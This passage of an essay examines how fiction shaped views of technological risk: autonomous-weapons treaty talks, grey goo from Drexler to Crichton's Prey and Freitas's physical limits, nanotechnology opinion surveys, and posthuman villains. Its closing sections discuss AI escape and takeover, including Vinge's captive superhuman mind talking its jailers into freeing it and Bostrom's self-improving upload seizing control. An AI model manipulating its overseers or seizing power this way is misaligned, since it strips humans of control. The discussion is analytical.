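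The null results could have missed the influence of *The Terminator*. By 2013 almost all American adults had heard of the film, and the phrase "autonomous weapon" may bring its metal skeleton to mind as readily as "killer robot" does. If so, both halves of the sample were thinking of the film, and comparing them could not reveal its influence. Changing a few words in a questionnaire would make it especially hard to detect what Gerbner called cultivation, in which decades of viewing slowly change what seems normal. The surveys are good evidence against McNeal, who was complaining about a slogan, but weaker evidence about whether forty years of films have made people warier of armed robots than they would otherwise be. They are also old, and Americans have since seen a great deal of real drone warfare on the news.

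### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Public opposition has not produced a treaty. Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. The convention has five protocols on specific kinds of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

For a while in 2026 the talks seemed to be making progress. In September, after negotiations led by the Netherlands, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A UN General Assembly resolution on the subject won the support of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations on a treaty, and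 he asked the convention's review conference in Geneva that November for "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting the negotiations.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives an almost hour-by-hour account of the drafting. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and then an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still committed countries to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and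 to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

Løvold, writing in a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames two countries in his headline. Most of the specific objections he describes from the final days came from Russia, but he says the United States also weakened the text. ABC News reports that advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia, and that the United States also wants more freedom to develop such weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Guterres had hoped for more. Countries now have until 2028 to work out an agreement, and they have not settled what legal force it will have.

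*The Terminator* probably could not have made much difference to this, for good or ill. Most governments already favoured negotiating, and a government with a veto does not need to win over the public in other countries. The phrase "killer robots" may have helped get the campaign into newspapers, but it could not change the consensus rule.

The day before the Geneva talks ended, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, meeting in Shenzhen, had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Reuters reported his remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes the agreement more narrowly, as covering major military strikes, and points out that neither government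 has explained how it would work.

Much depends on what "involved" means. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets is involved in the decision, but may not be exercising much judgement. Even so, if both governments kept to the narrower version, it would forbid letting a computer take over strategic defence, as Congress does in *Terminator 2*, but would probably still allow the drone over the road.

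## Grey goo, from Engines of Creation to Prey

Grey goo is a scenario in which tiny self-copying machines multiply without limit and consume living things. Unlike Skynet, they would need neither weapons nor a mind. The engineer K. Eric Drexler described the scenario in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that popularised the word "nanotechnology". Michael Crichton based his thriller *Prey* (2002) on a similar idea, and many scientists expected the novel to turn the public against their work.

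### The replicator in the bottle

Nanotechnology is the engineering of things between 1 and 100 nanometres across. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, or roughly the width of ten hydrogen atoms. Most people in the field make fine powders, coatings and small electronic parts. Drexler had a more ambitious idea, an "assembler" that would build objects atom by atom.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the subject, reprints Drexler's description of an assembler. It looks like a box with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. Behind the box, a device reads instructions from a long molecule whose bumps work like the holes in a punched paper tape. Conveyors bring up small groups of atoms, and the arm presses each group into place, where it bonds to the unfinished object. An assembler becomes a replicator if it also has a tape that describes the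 whole machine and some equipment for processing raw materials. Drexler estimated that all this would take fewer than 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to be safe. If the arm placed a million atoms a second, about the rate at which a fast enzyme handles molecules, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as some bacteria take.

A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2×10<sup>-17</sup> kilograms. If every copy immediately starts making copies, the population doubles every 1,000 seconds, and after *t* seconds it weighs 2×10<sup>-17</sup> × 2<sup>*t*/1000</sup> kilograms. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there are about 69 billion replicators with a combined weight of 1.4 milligrams, too little for anyone to notice. After about 18 hours they weigh a tonne, and after about 38 hours they weigh as much as the Earth. Drexler imagined this happening in a bottle of chemicals,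 and he pointed out that the chemicals would run out long before the replicators weighed that much.

A replicator would become dangerous if it could live outside the bottle. Drexler imagined artificial "plants" that could outcompete real ones, as Victor Frankenstein's creatures outcompete their rivals in Dominy and Yeakel's model. Even with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s, these "plants" could fill the world with foliage that no animal could eat. He also imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything, spread on the wind like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days. People who followed the subject called this danger the grey goo problem, though Drexler noted that the replicators need not be grey or gooey. The name was meant to suggest that replicators could destroy all life and still be less interesting than crabgrass.

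Drexler spent only about two pages of *Engines of Creation* on grey goo. He thought such a disaster could begin with a simple laboratory accident, and he suggested precautions such as building replicators that depend on some material they could not easily find in nature.

### Bear's cells, Joy's essay and Crichton's swarm

In Greg Bear's novel *Blood Music* (1985), the goo is made of living cells. Vergil Ulam, a genetic engineer, turns white blood cells into tiny computers that can learn. When his employer orders him to destroy them, he injects them into himself to smuggle them out of the laboratory. The cells multiply, spread to other people, and within days take apart nearly every living thing in North America. They are odd villains because they bear no grudge, ask people questions in simple English, and preserve the memories of those whose bodies they dissolve. Finally they leave for a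 universe made of thought, and the Earth is empty. Unlike Drexler's replicators, which could do their damage without any intelligence, Bear's cells are cleverer than the man who made them.

Fries writes in *Nanotechnology and the Gray Goo Scenario* that science fiction such as Greg Bear's *Blood Music* inspired the concept of grey goo, but offers no evidence that Drexler took it from Bear. In *Let Us Prey*, the historian McCray dates Drexler's first article on molecular engineering to 1981, four years before the novel came out. Drexler's influence on fiction is easier to document. Soon after *Engines of Creation* appeared, Stanley Schmidt, editor of the science-fiction magazine *Analog*, told his writers to read it and write about its ideas. Drexler recalled that people quickly came to see advanced nanotechnology "through the lens of fiction".

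The idea reached a much wider public in April 2000, when Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy suggested that some technologies, perhaps including nanotechnology, might be so dangerous that people should consider giving them up. Ball (2003), in *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction*, a talk at an American college, said that few people had worried about grey goo before this essay. Joy was a successful engineer writing about real research, so his warning had an authority that no novelist could have given it. His worry about replicators, however, came from reading Drexler.

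Crichton's *Prey* appeared in November 2002. Its narrator, Jack Forman, is an unemployed programmer who looks after his children while his wife, Julia, works for the company Xymos. At a laboratory in the Nevada desert, Xymos uses bacteria and assemblers to make flying robots too small to see, which work together in swarms. Some swarms have escaped and now reproduce and evolve. They also hunt, because their software comes from a program of Forman's that imitates predators chasing prey. A second, gentler kind lives inside people, including Julia, and gradually takes them over. Forman and a biologist kill the wild swarms with thermite, a mixture that burns hot enough to melt metal, and the rest with a virus that attacks the bacteria.

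The swarms in Prey threaten a few people in a desert. They might spread, but the hazard Crichton shows is a predator that improves faster than its makers can respond. This is not quite grey goo, a term he never uses in the novel. The cause is partly the technology and partly Xymos, a company that is short of money and cuts corners. In his introduction, Crichton warned that nanotechnology, biotechnology and computing could all release self-replicating things into the environment, and he hoped for international controls. He also took an epigraph from Drexler and added a five-page bibliography, so it is understandable that readers mistook the plot for a forecast.

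### What the doubling leaves out

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, made the first serious attempt to calculate how fast replicators could consume the living world, a process he called ecophagy. He was writing partly in response to Joy, and he worked for Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, so he had some interest in a reassuring answer. He nevertheless assumed that the smallest plausible replicator would have 70 million atoms and copy itself in 100 seconds, ten times faster than Drexler's. If doubling time were the only limit, its descendants would consume the living world in a little over two hours.

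The doubling calculation ignores fuel. Freitas estimated that building a kilogram of replicators would use about 100 megajoules with any method then foreseeable. Burning a kilogram of wood releases about 19, so replicators living on wood would have to burn more than five kilograms for every kilogram they added. Rock would be nearly useless as fuel, because the natural radioactivity of the Earth's crust supplies hundreds of billions of times less power, for a given volume, than designs for such machines require. Replicators could therefore eat forests but not the planet, and the 38 hours they would need to match the Earth's weight only illustrates how fast doubling goes. Freitas estimated that all living things weigh about 5×10<sup>15</sup> kilograms. Drexler's replicators would pass that weight after about 30 hours, and by then they would have run out of food.

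They would also run short of particular elements. Living matter is about 23% carbon, which suits machines made mainly of carbon. The designs that Freitas examined also contain 4% to 8% sulphur, but the human body contains only about 0.2%. Waiting for enough sulphur could make each copy take up to 41 times as long to build, though a better design might need less.

Replicators also have to reach their food. Freitas and Merkle list the conditions for continuous exponential growth, which include plentiful supplies, somewhere to put waste, room to move and a low death rate. Machines packed together on a surface soon run out of room. Only those at the edge can reach new material, so growth slows to the pace at which the edge advances. Even replicators carried by the wind at ten metres a second would need about a month to spread around the world from one starting point. This delay would help against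 an accident, which would probably start in one laboratory, but not much against an attack, because someone who released replicators at 10,000 places could cut the time to six hours.

The most stringent limit in Freitas's analysis is waste heat. The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only if it gets hotter, so any limit on temperature also limits how fast replicators can work. If they had to keep the average surface temperature below 27°C, they would reach the heat limit after turning only 0.001% of living matter into machines. The remaining 17 doublings would take less than five hours at Drexler's rate, but about seven months under the heat limit. To warm the world by only about 4°C, the replicators would need about 20 months. If they worked faster, they would be easier to detect, and eventually they would boil or burn the living matter they feed on.

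Heat also makes errors more likely. Freitas gives the example of a sensor ten nanometres across that misreads a tiny force 0.2% of the time at 27°C but 3% of the time at 227°C, which is about the temperature at which wood catches fire. Drexler had thought that a simple assembler might tolerate one error in every hundred million operations, and that mature ones might make one in 10<sup>15</sup>. If each atom takes one operation to place, a replicator of a billion atoms would contain about ten errors at the first rate. At the second, only one copy in a million would contain any. Some errors would do no harm, but if replicators break faster than they make working copies, their numbers fall.

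None of this rules grey goo out. Freitas concluded that it was very unlikely to arise by accident and that people could detect it early enough to stop it, provided that they had prepared. His "grey dust" variant shows how much depends on that preparation. The dust would float in the air, live on sunlight and carbon dioxide, and could darken the sky within two days of its release. The sky would be dark only about three and a half hours after instruments detected a 1% dimming. Freitas proposed a fleet of tiny robots, launched from a million sites with 88 kilograms of robots at each, that would drag a net through the whole atmosphere in a day. Nobody knows how to build either the fleet or the dust.

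He therefore recommended an immediate international moratorium on experiments with artificial life in the form of hardware that forages for itself, constant infrared surveillance from satellites, and a long research programme on defences. According to Freitas and Merkle, Joy, who had helped prompt the analysis, objected to relying on a defensive shield. They replied that giving up the research would be worse, because bans would fail and would mainly hold back the responsible groups who might develop defences. Their reply has some force, but it would apply to any dangerous technology and assumes that defenders would be ready in time.

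### The mistakes in Prey

*Don't let Crichton's Prey scare you* (Phoenix, 2003) examined the novel's science. Chris Phoenix had taken a class with Drexler and co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, so he wanted people to take molecular manufacturing seriously and thought *Prey* would make this harder. Even the name Xymos seemed to him to refer to Zyvex.

Many of the mistakes Phoenix found hardly affect the plot. Crichton confuses two kinds of microscope, and he confuses piezoelectric materials, which turn pressure into electricity, with photovoltaic ones, which turn light into electricity. He compares glass to Swiss cheese and says that atoms pass through it, but if they did, light bulbs and vacuum flasks would not last for decades. In the novel, one melted fire sprinkler sets off all the others, which happens only in films, and thermite explodes, when in reality it just burns.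 One of Crichton's robots is a ten-billionth of an inch long. Phoenix objected that this is the size of a single atom, but it is actually only about a fortieth of the width of a hydrogen atom.

Other mistakes matter more, because the danger in the story depends on them:

- The robots cannot reproduce by themselves. Assemblers make them from chemicals that bacteria supply, and Crichton never explains how a successful robot's program gets back to the assemblers to shape the next generation.
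- The robots' electronics need gallium and arsenic, and there is little of either in a desert or a human body.
- The swarms learn by dying off and leaving the fittest to breed. Yet they know how to live inside people, and even how to improve their looks and alter their behaviour, as soon as they get in.
- Within days, the swarms and some worms evolve to suit each other. Even if the swarms could change that quickly, worms could not.
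- A robot slips into a synapse, the gap across which one nerve cell signals to another. A robot the size of a bacterium is far too big.
- A virus that kills bacteria makes infected people melt in seconds, although the finished robots contain no bacteria.

Phoenix also doubted that a failing company could do the engineering. He thought grey goo would probably be harder to design than the Space Shuttle. Xymos makes something like it in weeks by adapting another product, even though it never solved the simpler problem of keeping a swarm together in a breeze. The complaint is fair, and it shows that *Prey* is a poor guide to how self-copying machines might go wrong, but not that such machines are safe.

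### A factory with rubber feet

By then Drexler had changed his mind about how people would make things with nanotechnology. In 2004 he and Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*, arguing that making useful products does not require a free-living replicator. A desktop factory full of nanoscale machinery could make the products, and the parts for more factories, from chemicals that people supply. A replicator living in the wild would also have to move around, find food and cope with mutations. Adding those abilities would be difficult and, for a manufacturer, pointless.

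If they are right, Drexler gave the wrong cause in 1986. A laboratory accident cannot release a foraging machine if nobody has built anything that could forage, just as a car factory cannot accidentally produce a car that lives on grass. The argument doesn't rule out malice, because someone who wanted a weapon might do the difficult engineering on purpose. Drexler and Phoenix accepted this, and Bostrom had also ranked misuse above accident.

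Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, an article for the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, explained that he had described a worst case in 1986 because he feared that people would be too enchanted by the benefits to think about the risks. He still thought it would have been irresponsible to leave the risks out, but he regretted how he had presented them. He wished he had not chosen such an "appealingly alliterative" name and suggested that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention. He also wished he had started talking sooner about desktop factories, which would have made people picture a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet.

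Other scientists thought even the factory was fantasy. Ball reported that George Whitesides, a chemist at Harvard, called Drexler's assemblers "less the solution of a problem than the hope for a miracle". Ball himself objected that atoms form and break bonds with whatever is near them, so they are hard to pick up and put down one at a time. He thought it would be more sensible to design molecules that assemble themselves, as the molecules in living cells do. Cells also show that machinery on this scale can exist and copy itself, so the disagreement is about whether anyone could build a version from stiffer materials and whether it would be worth the trouble.

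### The prince and the Royal Society

*Prey* came out at a bad moment for people trying to raise money for nanotechnology. The United States had launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and supporters wanted Congress to write it into law. Crichton appeared on television talk shows and toured seven cities, and rumours spread of a film, which never appeared. McCray, who attended meetings on nanotechnology and society in 2005 and 2006, remembers people still worrying over coffee about what effect the film might have.

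Scientists feared that the public would reject nanotechnology, as it had recently rejected genetically modified food in Britain and several other countries. *Nano threats and challenges*, a Physics World editorial from July 2003, blamed *Prey* for starting the latest bout of "nano-angst" and urged researchers to avoid glib answers, such as the remark that self-replicating objects already exist and are called bacteria. It also warned them not to expect the public to distinguish between kinds of nanotechnology, since scientists of all sorts had readily used the word in their grant applications.

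Campaigners did use the image. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a small Canadian organisation that had campaigned against genetically modified crops, published a report called *The Big Down*, which included the question "What if nanobots start building chairs and don't stop?" The robots may have drawn attention to the report, but its main demand was for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials, on the grounds that nanoparticles, extremely small grains of ordinary substances, might contaminate living things. Companies were already selling products that contained nanoparticles, including sunscreens.

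In the spring of 2003, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried too. *New Technologies* (Moore, 2003), a paper by an adviser at America's National Science Foundation, quotes the headline "Prince launches crusade against 'grey goo' science" and refers to his "alleged concerns" after reading *Prey*. Fries says that the prince asked for a scientific report after reading it. Scientists had reason to take notice, because he had helped to start the argument over genetically modified food. This is the best-known example of *Prey* frightening a public figure, but it rests largely on headlines that he later disowned. He wrote in the *Independent on Sunday* in July 2004 that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and did not believe that tiny robots would devour the planet.

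British officials were already thinking about the subject before those headlines. In February 2003, Ball mentioned that the government had recently commissioned a task force on the safety of nanotechnology, and that the science minister had admitted to worrying mainly about grey goo. Later that year the government asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and the Royal Academy of Engineering for a full study of nanotechnology's benefits and problems.

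"Nanoscience and nanotechnologies: opportunities and uncertainties", published by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering in July 2004, discussed grey goo in an appendix and gave far more attention to nanoparticles. The academies had found no evidence that anyone would be able to build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. Nanoparticles were a concern because a substance that is harmless in larger grains may behave differently as a nanoparticle, partly because small particles have much more surface for their weight and partly because they may reach parts of the body that larger ones cannot. The academies did not report that nanoparticles had made people ill, but they recommended precautions because the hazard was uncertain. They advised that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances, that an independent scientific committee check them before companies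 put them in products such as cosmetics, and that people avoid releasing them into the environment as far as possible until more was known.

### The backlash that did not come

In 2004 Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie of North Carolina State University conducted the first representative telephone survey of Americans' views on nanotechnology, with 1,536 respondents. *Nanotechnology and the Public* (Flagg 2005), a review of twenty studies for a network of science museums, gives the fullest account of their findings on *Prey*. Only 8% of respondents had read the novel or talked about it, and they were not significantly more or less likely than the rest to think the risks of nanotechnology outweighed the benefits.

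The researchers also named five risks and asked people which was most important to avoid. Loss of personal privacy to tiny surveillance devices came first, with 32%. An arms race came second. The uncontrolled spread of nano-robots came last, behind damage to health from tiny particles and loss of jobs. About four in ten expected the benefits to outweigh the risks, and about as many expected the two to be equal. The Washington Times (2004) took the results as a reason for policymakers to keep supporting the field.

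The finding about *Prey* is weaker than it looks. Eight per cent of the sample is about 123 people, and a group that small can differ from everyone else by about nine percentage points through chance alone, so the survey could have missed a modest effect. People also chose whether to read the novel, and those who buy a thriller about nanotechnology may like technology more than most. McCray cites the same survey as showing that *Prey* made people more positive, which is hard to reconcile with Flagg's account and would face the same objection. But the ranking of the risks doesn't depend on who had read the book. If reviews, headlines and conversation had been spreading a fear of swarms through the population, some of that fear should have shown up in the ranking.

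Another American telephone survey, in 2004, had similar results. Dietram Scheufele and Bruce Lewenstein found that 16% of 706 people agreed that nanotechnology might lead to the uncontrollable spread of tiny self-replicating robots, while 60% agreed that it might cost people their privacy. The 16% agreed only that the robots might spread this way, and only after an interviewer suggested it. Joachim Schummer looked at which books Amazon's customers bought together and found no direct link between *Prey* and any non-fiction book, so the novel doesn't seem to have led many readers to study the subject either.

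The surveys also suggest that people were calm because few of them knew much about nanotechnology. Fewer than half of adults in the United States, Canada and Britain had heard of it, and only about a fifth could give any definition. McCray's father was an exception. When McCray told him in 2006 that he was helping to start a nanotechnology research centre, his father already knew that nanotechnology meant "those tiny machines that scientists are trying to build" and that they might take over. McCray concluded that his father had borrowed his copy of *Prey*. Someone who knows nothing else about a technology can get their whole idea of it from one novel, but there were too few such readers to affect a national poll.

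When researchers interviewed visitors at a Chicago science museum in 2002, the visitors seldom brought up science fiction, and some of those who did were joking about groundless fears. Alpert, in *Public Engagement with Nanoscale Science and Engineering*, took this as evidence that the public was "just not that naive". The interviews took place the year *Prey* came out and covered only 41 groups of people who had chosen to visit a science museum, so they are weak evidence on their own. In 2005, Macoubrie ran focus groups across the United States and gave participants several pages to read about nanotechnology. They worried about unforeseen effects, health and regulation. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology and Public Attitudes* (2005), they were concerned that there was too little research on long-term harm to people and the environment.

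Scientists shared this concern, and felt it more strongly. In 2007 Scheufele, Elizabeth Corley and their colleagues compared a national telephone survey with the answers of 363 leading American nanotechnology researchers. Occupational Health & Safety's *Nanotechnology Survey* reports that more than 30% of the scientists thought nanotechnology might endanger human health, compared with 20% of the public, and that 20% of the scientists expected new kinds of pollution, compared with 15% of the public. By contrast, the public had been more worried than the experts about nuclear power and genetically modified food. Scheufele explained that the scientists were saying nobody had done the research, not that there were problems. The public's lower figures may reflect ignorance more than confidence, since most people had hardly thought about the subject.

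### Nanoparticles and the money for studying them

Drexler complained that the fuss over grey goo had diverted attention from more serious matters, and Alpert called such fears a smoke screen obscuring worries about health, privacy and jobs. Fries, drawing on the literary scholar Colin Milburn, suggests more cynically that grey goo became a convenient scapegoat. Scientists and businesses could let it stand for every danger of nanotechnology, show that it was fiction, and so make the remaining dangers look smaller.

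The American law of 2003 gives this some support. A trade group, the NanoBusiness Alliance, kept molecular manufacturing out of the bill's funding, and one of its leaders dismissed the idea as "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". President Bush signed the law in December 2003, a year after *Prey* came out. It provided $3.7 billion over four years for the rest of the field, a very good result for the people who had worried about Crichton's novel. But lobbyists could have had other reasons for excluding Drexler. Eminent chemists thought his machines were impossible, and companies with products to sell had little use for a technology that might be decades away.

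The claim that grey goo crowded out the study of nanoparticles fits the record less well. The ETC Group described grey goo and then asked for a moratorium on nanoparticles. The British government, which had a minister who worried about grey goo, commissioned a study that was mostly about other things. In the United States, according to McCray, scientists and research managers responded to Joy, Crichton and the campaigners by supporting more research into the social and ethical side of nanotechnology. In 2005 the National Science Foundation paid for two centres to do this research, at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. McCray, who helped to write the Santa Barbara proposal, thinks it would be an exaggeration to say that *Prey* brought this about. Congress also had the example of the Human Genome Project, which had set aside 5% of its budget for ethical,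 legal and social questions.

On balance, the idea of grey goo probably drew a little more money and attention to nanotechnology's nearer-term hazards, mainly by making scientists worry about how the public would react. But some of that money went to studies of society, when the most pressing question was what nanoparticles do in the lungs. Five years after *Prey* appeared, the researchers in Scheufele's survey still said they did not know.

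Drexler's complaint is more convincing about the danger he cared about most, that governments and companies might deliberately misuse very powerful manufacturing. Cobb and Macoubrie's respondents put an arms race second on their list, far above runaway robots. The Royal Society could recommend a safety committee to deal with sunscreen, but it had no comparable remedy for an arms race. Neither did Crichton, whose heroes only have to burn a swarm.

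## Posthuman villains and the fear of being replaced

One kind of swarm in *Prey* slowly takes people over from inside, which is frightening in a different way from being eaten. Stories about posthumans rely on this fear, that something stronger or cleverer will take humanity's place and have no reason to ask permission. Four villains show how much the fear can vary: Khan and the Borg from *Star Trek*, the Blight from a novel by Vernor Vinge, and the TITANs from the role-playing game *Eclipse Phase*. The Blight and the TITANs were never human, so they are not strictly posthuman, but they leave ordinary people just as helpless.

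### Khan, the Borg, the Blight and the TITANs

Khan Noonien Singh first appeared in "Space Seed", a 1967 episode of *Star Trek*, in which the crew of the starship *Enterprise* finds him and dozens of his followers asleep in a drifting spacecraft. Scientists had bred them to be stronger and cleverer than other people. In dialogue reproduced by the magazine Reactor, the ship's science officer, Spock, recalls that a group of these "young supermen" seized power in more than 40 countries in 1993. Khan ruled over a quarter of the Earth before ordinary humans won the Eugenics Wars. The scientists had failed to foresee that "superior ability breeds superior ambition", a line quoted in Baker's *Khan Noonien Singh*. Captain Kirk calls Khan the best of the tyrants, and some of the officers rather admire him. Khan does not want to exterminate anyone, and the fear in the story is that an elite bred for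 superior ability would use it to rule everyone else.

The Borg, introduced in 1989 in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, absorb people rather than rule them. They are part flesh and part machine, and they share a single mind called the Collective. They inject captives with microscopic machines and replace parts of their bodies. The captives lose their names and wills, and the Collective gains their knowledge. One of them, Seven of Nine, was a human child called Annika Hansen when the Borg took her. After a starship crew cuts her off from the Collective, she demands to go back. Her wish to return is more disturbing than Khan's tyranny, because his subjects know that they have lost something.

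In Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), a mind's location in the galaxy limits how intelligent it can be. Earth lies in a region where nothing can think much better than a human. The Powers, whose minds humans cannot understand at all, live far outside it. Human researchers open an ancient archive near the Powers' territory and wake the Blight, which kills a Power, takes over civilisations and controls people like puppets. The heroes stop the Blight without ever really understanding it, using a device they don't understand either. The device spreads the region of slow thought across thousands of light years, which also ruins many innocent civilisations.

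The TITANs of *Eclipse Phase* (2009) are military AIs that learn to improve themselves. They kill most of humanity, leave the Earth uninhabitable and send out machines to collect people's heads, so that they can copy the minds inside into computers. Then they vanish. The part of the rulebook meant only for the person running the game adds that an alien virus had infected them, so building clever machines was only part of the cause. The game doesn't present posthumans in general as villains. The players' own characters keep backup copies of their minds and change bodies when they need to, but they fear someone else doing this to them by force.

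### Vinge's forecast

Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. In March 1993, the year after his novel came out, he presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this event the Singularity because existing ways of predicting the future would stop working beyond it.

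Vinge's argument starts with how fast minds can try things out. Evolution solves problems only through the survival and death of animals. Humans can imagine the results instead, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A superhuman mind would be faster still. It could also work on designing a better mind, which could then do the same, as the mathematician I. J. Good had pointed out in the 1960s. Vinge did not think that governments could prevent this, even if they were terrified of it. Every advance in automation gives its owner an economic or military advantage, so a country that banned one would only ensure that somebody else got it first.

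Vinge listed four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves, large networks might do so together with their users, people might connect themselves closely to computers, or biologists might find ways to improve the brain. Vinge had hoped that improving people would be clearly safer than building machines. But a reader of a draft pointed out that it would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge agreed that this was a danger. Humans evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, whereas a mind built from nothing might not have that history. This is close to Spock's explanation of Khan, but Vinge adds an evolutionary reason.

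Vinge's paper also describes a counterpart to the Borg. Vinge expected superhuman minds to exchange information much faster than speech allows, until pieces of one self could be copied and merged with another. He thought this would happen even if everything went well, and that it might let people truly know one another or might be a nightmare. As an example of the nightmare, he cited Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers*, which a magazine began to serialise in 1986, more than two years before the Borg appeared on television. It is not known whether the Borg's creators had read Swanwick, or whether Vinge had the Borg in mind.

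The Blight is the villain closest to the paper, and in this case we partly know whether the idea or the story came first. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge describes his opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". That was nine years before *A Fire Upon the Deep* came out, so he did not get the idea from the novel's plot. He did give other writers some credit, citing Greg Bear's *Blood Music* for a picture of the great change happening in hours and suggesting that science-fiction writers had perhaps been the first to feel its effects. When they tried to work out the future carefully, they ran into "an opaque wall" only a few decades ahead. *A Fire Upon the Deep* avoids this difficulty by confining the incomprehensible minds to one part of the galaxy, which lets Vinge write about the rest.

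Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind is a human mind running faster. If one were held captive and ran a million times faster than its jailers' minds, it could do a year of thinking in about half a minute of their time, and he had little doubt that it would eventually offer "helpful advice" that set it free. A strongly superhuman mind would be a better kind of mind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever arrive at a human insight. If not, humans may be no more able to understand a strongly superhuman mind than a dog is to understand humans.

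This is a good reason for modesty about such minds, but it doesn't show that they are completely unpredictable. In the online debate collected in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, one contributor argued that humans might foresee some of these intelligences' behaviour even if humans were like ants beside them. General principles such as natural selection might apply to minds that nobody could understand in detail. A mind that people can't understand might be hostile, but it might equally be kind or indifferent, so its incomprehensibility proves less than a reader of the novel may feel it does.

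Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," according to Mental Floss' *7 Books That Imagine What Happens After the Singularity* (2026), which includes Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Other experts objected that AI still depended on human input and control.

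### An upload that upgrades itself

An upload is a mind transferred from a brain to a computer by reproducing the brain's workings in software. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, which cites Vinge's, Bostrom described how an upload could take over the world. In his scenario, uploads arrive before AI of human ability. An upload is much easier to improve than a brain, because someone can run it faster, give it more hardware or tidy up its structure. Past a certain point it may be clever enough to improve itself, and each version will be better at finding the next improvement. If this happens suddenly, one upload becomes superhuman while everyone else stays much as they were. It could then invent new technologies and stop anybody else from uploading, and the future would reflect the wishes of one possibly selfish person.

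Bostrom called existential disasters like this "shrieks", in which some kind of posthuman world comes about but is only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable. His upload is much more like Khan than like the TITANs, who upload other people. It has human ambitions but, unlike Khan, gets too far ahead for an alliance of ordinary humans to defeat it. Bostrom does not mention Khan, and there is no evidence that he was thinking of him.

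The TITANs appeared seven years after Bostrom's paper. Players of *Eclipse Phase* usually work for a secret organisation that protects humanity from "x-risks", short for existential risks, so the game's designers evidently knew the scholarly vocabulary. It is unknown whether they took it directly from Bostrom or from others who had picked it up. The forced uploading also resembles a possibility raised in Vinge's paper. Vinge thought extinction might not be the most frightening outcome, because superhuman minds could find uses for minds of human ability as components. Some of these components might be so single-minded that today they would be in a mental hospital.

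Bostrom thought that shrieks had "substantial probability", but he gave no figure for the upload scenario. It depends on uploads coming first, which now looks unlikely. In October 2024 scientists published a complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a map is still a long way from a working copy. AI has advanced far more quickly. However, the later steps of the argument do not require the mind to have once been human, and Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence as another way to reach a shriek.

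He also described how replacement could happen without a villain. Uploads and other machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so the kinds that used their resources most productively would soon outnumber the rest. The "hobbyists", which spent part of their time on music or play, would fall behind and eventually disappear if nobody could reliably enforce their property rights. The survivors might do nothing that people now value, and might not even be conscious. A society could prevent this by taxing the most ruthless competitors to support the hobbyists, but it would lose out to societies that didn't, unless a single authority governed them all.

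This scenario would make a bad episode of *Star Trek*, so good-story bias may lead people to underrate it. But Bostrom did not claim to have proved it. He called his reasoning "something like a suggestive narrative minus literary embellishments".

### Equality, dignity and the enhanced

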